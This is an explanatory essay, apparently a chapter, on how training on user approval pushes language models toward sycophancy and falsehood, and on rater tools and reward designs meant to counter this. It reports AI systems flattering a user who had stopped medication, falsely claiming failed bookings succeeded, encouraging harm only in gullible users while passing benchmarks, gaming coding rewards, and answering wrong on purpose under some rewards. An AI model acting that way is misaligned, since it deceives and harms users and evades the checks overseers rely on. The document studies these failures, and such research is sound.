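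OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects examples that users reported. In one, a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

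### A new reward among several

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

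OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Let w be the share of the weight given to thumbs:

combined reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point below a candid one on the primary signal and 2 points above it on thumbs. If thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's combined lead is 3w − 1, so training favours flattery when w is more than a third. If the original model flatters 20% of the time and β is 0.5, training with w = 0.2 reduces this to 10%, while w = 0.5 raises it to 40%, even though the primary signal's scores are the same in both cases.

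### Why the checks missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

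OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial users liked the new model. But the test largely measured the same kind of approval that training had just increased, so a good result could not show that the model was winning approval in the wrong way.

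The A/B test also helped OpenAI choose which version to release. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, and OpenAI released it. User approval therefore influenced the result twice, first as a reward in training and then in the choice among finished models.

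Only the expert testers raised doubts. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because trial users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

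It is less clear why the public objected to a model that trial users had liked. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy a single compliment and notice only after many conversations that ChatGPT praises every idea. Another possible reason is that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

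### How much were the thumbs to blame?

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would have required training the same model with and without it, and OpenAI reported no such comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. That finding makes the thumbs signal the main suspected cause, but their report includes no measurements.

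Some of the sycophancy also predated the update. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In its first account, OpenAI mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an established part of its training, so this feedback may have contributed to the earlier problem too.

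The system prompt is another possible cause. Goldman (2025), writing for Fortune, quotes a version, published by a user known as Pliny, that told the model to "match the user's vibe". The revised prompt told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI said changing the prompt quickly removed much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the old prompt caused it, since a new instruction can also suppress a habit learned in training. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, warned Goldman that such an instruction might teach a model to avoid only obvious flattery.

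OpenAI reported that the update made ChatGPT sycophantic, but it gave no figures on factual errors before and after. When ChatGPT told someone that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential", that was bad judgment more than a false statement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe pleasing falsehoods, such as ChatGPT telling a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. But their cases come from the spring and summer of 2025, when people used several versions of ChatGPT, and individual cases can't show whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down made falsehoods more frequent. The episode is much better evidence that user approval can mislead a company about whether to release an update than that it made ChatGPT less accurate.

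### A click and a rating

Unlike annotators, who rate the answers they are given, users rate only when they choose to. Suppose a flattering answer delights one user in ten and irritates two in ten. If 5% of the delighted users click thumbs-up and 1% of the irritated users click thumbs-down, 71% of the ratings are positive, even though the answer irritated twice as many users as it delighted.

Nobody tells users what a click should mean. In the data from Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found that replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. They trained one version of the model with a modest weight on predicted hearts and another with three times that weight. In a live test, the second version received 28% more hearts than a model trained without predicted hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye"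 rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Some of its conversations consisted of one farewell after another. Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain amounted to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

Some users also respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, according to *WildReward* (2026), which describes a way to extract ratings from users' follow-up messages. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern, and filtering the data barely reduced it.

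Users don't have to check facts, so a reward model trained on their clicks may learn little about accuracy. Han and colleagues noticed that people often gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct. But the resulting reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

Finally, users have a personal stake in the answer. A person may have something to lose when a model criticises their business plan, while an annotator rating the same criticism does not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general.

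The pattern changed when the distortion appeared to have actually happened. Ratings were still above average if it affected the user's view of reality, but well below average if it affected their value judgments or actions. This may be because people notice when they regret a decision but usually can't tell when they have come to believe something false. If so, thumbs are least reliable when the error is a false belief.

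User feedback is still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users bring problems that no annotator would think to test. Experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that annotators can be misled too. However, a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators on average, whereas a conversation with a user contains clues about that person.

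### Simulated users who reward bad answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published about five months before the ChatGPT update, studied what a model can learn from such clues. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give the ratings. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers used KTO, the method for yes/no ratings, to train it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The conversations began from 128,000 different openings in four settings.

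| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Push the user towards trying it |
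| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The booking setting is the closest to rewarding a false statement, because the booking tool returned an error that only the model could read, and the model learned to report a successful booking.

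Every user in these first tests rewarded bad answers, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic for the therapy setting. They therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. Most were described as independent and gave better ratings to sound advice. A minority were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. When the descriptions did not call these users gullible, the model could still use other differences to tell the groups apart.

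A small calculation shows how so few users can affect the way the model answers them. Suppose that the easily influenced 2% approve 90% of encouraging answers and 40% of honest ones, while everyone else approves 10% of encouraging answers and 80% of honest ones. If the model had to answer everyone in the same way, honest answers would get 79% approval and encouraging ones 12%. But if the model can tell the groups apart, it gets the most approval by encouraging the 2% and being honest with the rest. The RLHF formula compares answers to the same prompt, so the best answer for one kind of user doesn't depend on how rare that user is. Rarity only reduces the number of examples the model can learn from.

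Under these numbers, targeting raises average approval from 79% to 80%, so a developer who watched only the average would see a slight improvement. In the actual experiment, standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the targeting either. The model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same on them as the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking, for instance by remarking on the weather in New York. The filter was worse at detecting this subtler tactic.

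Williams and colleagues simulated the users who rated these answers and wrote the instructions that made them reward harm. The experiment therefore can't show how many ChatGPT users rate this way, or how strongly a commercial model with other reward signals would respond. It does show that a company can't assume other ratings will outweigh those of a few bad raters. The ChatGPT update failed differently, because the flattery was widespread enough for users to notice within two days.

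### What developers did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of usefulness beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It does not explain what changed, or whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings remained a training reward.

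GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of the newer models can set the chatbot's warmth themselves, so OpenAI doesn't have to train a friendlier tone into everyone's model.

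In December 2025, Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman had declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Tangermann relays in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and the top place on LM Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Tangermann sees this as a return to chasing engagement at the risk of more sycophancy. "Better use" could also mean filtering or interpreting the signals more carefully. But aiming for the top of the leaderboard is still risky, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that its voters strongly preferred agreement.

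Meta has described its later practice in more detail in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how it trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried predicting five user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. It used only the predictions of thumbs-up and of whether the user would continue the conversation, and only to help select replies as training examples. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

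This made annotators the main judges instead of users, but it did not make truth the goal. The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the company judged each new model by how much people used it. An annotator who follows such instructions perfectly may still prefer a false reply that is entertaining.

Other developers have gone further towards training on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a maker of coding software, releases new versions of its programming model, observes how users respond and turns the responses into rewards. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. Users kept the model's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

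Whether a programmer keeps an edit is probably a better sign of quality than a thumbs-up, because faulty code often fails when someone runs it. The model still learned to raise its reward without doing the work. It issued broken commands that avoided a negative score, and it asked unnecessary clarifying questions instead of making edits, which worked like abstaining without a penalty.

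## Can better tools help raters catch false statements?

Most tools for raters are meant to lower the miss rate m. But their false alarms can lower c, the share of correct answers that raters approve, so a tool that catches more errors can still push a model in an unwanted direction.

### Answers that come with their sources

A rater checking an answer on an unfamiliar subject normally has to look for evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model supply it instead. They connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser, where it could run searches, open pages and copy passages, and trained it to write answers that cited those passages. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

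Raters only had to judge whether a claim was supported, not whether it was true. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues consider support much easier to judge than truth. Schulman, who worked on the project, said on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that the raters didn't necessarily know anything about the topics and would have struggled without the citations.

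On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the best model answered 75% of questions truthfully, more than any version of GPT-3 in the comparison. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the references helped raters catch. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether their model hallucinated less than GPT-3, because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

A citation is little use to a rater who never opens the page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that shows a short passage beside each answer. The software lets the model quote only text that is on the page, so it cannot invent a quotation.

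Raters approved an answer if it was plausible and the quotation convinced them that it was true. The best versions of GopherCite passed on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. The raters evidently read the quotations, because only 3.5% of reference answers passed when the researchers paired them with a random sentence from the relevant Wikipedia article. A right answer with a poor quotation therefore loses approval. Even with passages that people had picked as evidence, reference answers passed only 83.5% of the time, so judging by support can lower c.

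GopherCite did not improve results on TruthfulQA, because a quotation can support a claim without making it true. The quoted page may describe a fictional world or just be wrong. WebGPT also sometimes quoted unreliable pages, and one of its TruthfulQA answers included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Suppose that any one page has a 5% chance of containing a passage that seems to support a particular false claim. A model that reads 20 unrelated pages then has a 64% chance of finding at least one such passage. A rater who checks only the quotation, however carefully, would approve the claim whenever the model found one.

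Raters can also do the searching themselves. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators label three similar batches of comparisons with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each batch. The starting model's average benchmark score was 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
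| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

The full protocol required annotators to use a search engine whenever they had to check facts. It also gave them detailed rules for each type of task, so the improvement can't be attributed to searching alone. The scores measure the reward model, so they are only indirect evidence that the annotators themselves made fewer mistakes.

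### AI critics and false alarms

An AI critic reads an answer and lists possible faults for the rater to check. In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. However, the team's measurements suggested that even large models may leave relevant knowledge out of their critiques.

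OpenAI followed this in 2024 with CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, reports that CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, which is direct evidence that ordinary rating misses errors.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The team had trained it with RLHF, so raters could approve a convincing invented bug, just as they could approve a false statement from other models trained this way. As a safeguard, the researchers had people insert bugs into programs, so that they knew of at least one real bug for CriticGPT to find. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

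Developers can make a critic list more possible faults, but it will usually raise more false alarms too. The threshold formula, (a − m) / (c − m), shows the effect on the answering model. The table uses the earlier invented rates (c = 0.9, m = 0.6 and a = 0.4). It assumes that raters believe every warning and that the critic is equally likely to flag errors raters would have caught and errors they would have missed.

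| Critic | m | c | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | even a sure falsehood pays |
| Flags 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 0.30 | 0.81 | 20% |
| Flags 80% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones | 0.12 | 0.54 | 67% |

The stricter critic removes the reward for guessing, but it also teaches the model to withhold an answer it has a 60% chance of getting right. Most of its warnings may also be false, because most claims are true. In Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Of the claims they could settle, 21% were wrong. At that rate, the stricter critic would flag about 17 wrong claims and 32 right ones in every hundred. A rater who noticed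 this might start to ignore the warnings.

### Two models that argue

In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy for selective quotation, since each model could quote passages that the other had omitted.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debates between language models help judges choose the right answer in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, published in 2024. They used QuALITY, the collection of long passages that Wen and colleagues used in their reading experiment. The debating models could read the passage, but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Accuracy rose from 48% to 76% for judges that were language models.

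Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, wrong answers became more convincing and people missed more of them. Persuasive skill may therefore be less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent argues for the right answer.

Two studies from 2022 found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) concludes from later work that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but that the benefit is small and extra rounds add nothing when the judge has the same information.

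Debate also can't help with a question like when Kalai's birthday is if neither model learned the date, unless the models have a search tool. Without one, neither model has better grounds for its answer than the other, so the judge can only compare how well they argue.

### People and an AI fact-checker together

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to combine people and AI in a way that would be more accurate than either alone. They note that CriticGPT had outperformed individual people, but that people working with it had done no better than CriticGPT alone.

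The participants were crowdworkers whom the researchers had not selected for skill at checking facts. They had to decide whether a single sentence from a chatbot's reply was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's Bard had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

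The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
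|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 75.1% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowdworkers' majority verdict where its confidence was 62% or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers who saw the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the crowdworkers' majority was right on 71.3%. The whole gain from combining the AI's and crowdworkers' judgments came from these sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

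Practice may explain much of the result in the last row of the table. The unaided verdicts came from the first round, while the round with quotations was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combination reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. By then, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The gain on the low-confidence sentences was slightly more than the six points that quotations had added in an earlier round.

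### Do raters repeat the tool's mistakes?

A common objection to all these tools is that raters who trust them will repeat the tools' errors. Jain and colleagues tested this by giving different parts of the AI's output to separate groups, which averaged about 72 people. The next table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The 45% in the third row is inferred from the other averages in that row.

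| What raters saw from the AI | Accuracy when its verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The objection holds for the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Raters who saw them did worse than chance when the AI was wrong, even though the screen warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance. Quotations and search results, by contrast, helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, presumably because raters could still use the evidence to reach their own conclusion.

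On these figures, showing the verdict and reasoning raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Suppose, though, that five raters make independent mistakes and a developer trains a model on their majority vote. The majority is right 75% of the time if each rater is right 64% of the time, but only 41% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. Adding raters therefore makes the training labels less accurate on the sentences that the tool gets wrong, even when the tool raises average accuracy.

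Schulman said on the TalkRL podcast that a large, noisy set of ratings can be as good as a small, clean one, and that consistent biases worry him more than noise. If a checking tool consistently misses one kind of error, most raters who follow it will approve that error, and a model in training can learn to produce it.

Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters who saw this simple form of debate were 64.9% accurate, slightly below the 67.3% of unaided raters, although the difference could be due to chance. The debate didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, so raters may have ignored it. They had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

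Quotations stopped helping once raters had more practice, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence score now lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who tests a tool on beginners may therefore misjudge how well it works for experienced annotators.

AI checkers can also be influenced by the answer they are checking. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer around each claim, four open models became much more likely to accept the claim. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim, its date and the relevant passage, but 93% with the full answer added, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. Two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed comparatively little. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details, a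 serious weakness in a tool for catching wrong answers.

### Giving the tools to AI judges

AI judges can use search tools as well. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that splits an answer into separate facts, checks each against web search results and gives the findings to the judge. Its other modules run code and check arithmetic. The researchers generated pairs of long factual answers and planted factual errors in one answer of each pair, so they knew which was better.

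Three people also judged every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the correct answer in 76.83% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs.

With ties excluded, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the correct answer a lead of 1.2 points, so training on these choices would favour the truth. But planted errors may be easier to catch than errors that remain after training on human approval. The two answers were also designed to differ in accuracy, whereas in ordinary data a false answer may win because it is longer or better written.

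How much the tools helped AI judges depended heavily on the judges' instructions. When told only to choose the better answer, GPT-4o agreed with the known result 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt that had it write its own answer first, the same model reached 78% without the tool and 80% with it. Better instructions alone therefore gave most of the benefit. With tools, the best AI judges did better than the human annotators on this task. Developers can also use such checkers directly as rewards, without a rater.

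### Waiting for the consequences

Another approach is to delay the rater's judgment. Liang and colleagues did this to train the shop assistant that left far fewer buyers with regrets, using a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the assistant replies, a simulation shows what would happen if the customer acted on the reply, and the rater judges the conversation only after seeing that outcome.

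Raters who see the outcome don't have to find the false statement themselves, because they can see whether the television has 8K resolution. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. They argue on theoretical grounds that hindsight can help even when the AI itself produces the simulation.

However, the simulation has to get the relevant facts right. A simulated shop can do this by looking up the product in its own list. But if a model wrongly classifies a medicine as harmless and also simulates what happens to the patient, the simulated outcome may make the mistake look correct. Many false statements also have no visible consequences, and someone who reads the wrong birthday for Kalai, for example, may never find out.

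### What a careful check costs

Niwa and colleagues paid three professional annotators a total of about $7.50 per claim to check claims against web pages the researchers had already collected. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking one answer cost about $85. WebGPT's training and evaluation used roughly 21,500 comparisons. If those answers had contained as many claims, checking both answers in every comparison this way would have cost about $3.6 million.

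A thumbs-up, by contrast, costs a company almost nothing, which may be a large part of why developers train on unchecked judgments.

Checking statements still takes raters a long time when they have tools to help. Each comparison for WebGPT took about ten minutes on average, even though the model had collected the evidence. In the DeepMind study, every form of assistance made raters slower, probably because it gave them more to read. Much of the raters' work also goes unused in training. Nakano and colleagues had raters mark the support for individual claims, but trained only on the final preference because the extra information did not significantly improve the reward model. Schulman said it was frustrating to spend perhaps half an hour of a rater's time to get a single bit of information.

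Having people check only the claims an AI checker is unsure about would save much more. If people checked 15% of claims, as in the DeepMind study, the human cost would fall from about $85 to $12 an answer. But the AI also makes mistakes when it is confident. The reported accuracies imply that it misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, including about 125 that no person would have checked. A developer could also have people check a random sample of the claims the AI is confident about, to learn how often it is wrong and which kinds of false statement it misses.

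## Can the reward be changed so that guessing no longer pays?

Even a checker that never missed an error would leave guessing profitable if "I don't know" earned nothing. Developers can remove that incentive by changing the points. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, the developer picks a confidence threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then earns on average

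p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, one with a 75% chance earns nothing, and one with a 50% chance loses a point. A random guess at Kalai's birthday loses 2.99.

The reward that Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 (2, 0 or −3 points) follows the same rule, with t = 0.6 and every score doubled. The rule needs a known right answer, so it suits question sets with an answer key better than ordinary conversations.

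### Plus one, zero, minus one

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tried the simplest version, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets t at 0.5. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

Their training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to each question. It makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a group consists of one false date and one "I don't know". If everything except a right answer scores −1, the two replies tie and training favours neither. If abstaining scores 0, "I don't know" is above the average of −0.5 and becomes more likely. In a group with one right answer and one abstention, the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The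 same score of 0 can therefore encourage abstaining on questions the model always gets wrong and discourage it on questions the model can answer.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets, when the model had to answer from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Demonstrations of the right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
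| Demonstrations, with "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| +1 for right, −1 for anything else | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL (+1, 0, −1) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training on demonstrations of right answers made the model give wrong answers far more often, as Schulman's account of the Han Solo example would predict. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half while lowering accuracy by about one point. The model trained without credit for abstaining answered an additional 48.5% of the questions compared with TruthRL, but its share of right answers was only 5.7 points higher. In effect, about one in eight of the extra answers was right, so abstaining was the better choice under the TruthRL reward.

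The trained model did not follow the threshold perfectly. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, it was right 8.2% of the time and wrong 16.0% of the time, so only about a third of its answers were correct. It would have scored better by abstaining on every question. The model did better when it could read retrieved documents. In that setting, training raised its accuracy from 38% to 44% and cut wrong answers from 54% to 19%.

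Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has an expected score of 2p − 1. When abstaining scores r, answering therefore has the higher expected score if p is above (1 + r)/2. Their results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Points for abstaining | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
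|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score for abstaining, but their main measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also scores an abstention as 0. On a measure that gave half a point for abstaining, the model in the last row would lead by about 52 to 49. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

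Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. After training on demonstrations that included "I don't know", Llama declined 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The version trained with TruthRL declined 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, found that Llama 3 8B sometimes abstained on questions it usually got right on other attempts. They therefore made the score for abstaining depend on the model's other answers to the same question. With their default settings, an abstention earns about 0.44 points if the other attempts include five wrong answers and one right one, and loses 0.44 if they include five right answers and one wrong one. They report fewer wrong answers than strong earlier methods on three question sets. Their reward also penalises confident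 errors more heavily, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the abstention score alone.

### Asking for a probability

A threshold forces the model either to answer or to abstain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

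reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81.

Like the penalty in pretraining, the squared penalty is a proper scoring rule. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the stated confidence is 70%, 0.25 if it is 50% and 0.30 if it is 100%.

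A model that states its true probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. However, it has no reason to abstain. A random guess at Kalai's birthday earns slightly more than zero on average if the model gives its confidence as 0.3%. Under RLCR, the model can therefore keep guessing as long as it labels the guess as one.

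Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration gap there |
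|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the gap on the kind of question it trained on, with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

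### When being wrong on purpose scores better

The size of the penalty matters. If we double it, a model that states its true probability earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores exactly 0, because that confidence is accurate. The model therefore scores better by deliberately answering wrong on any question it has less than an even chance of getting right. With a logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, the threshold rises to about 65%.

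In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn to exploit such rewards. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of the same paragraph questions and sorted the results by difficulty.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
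| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
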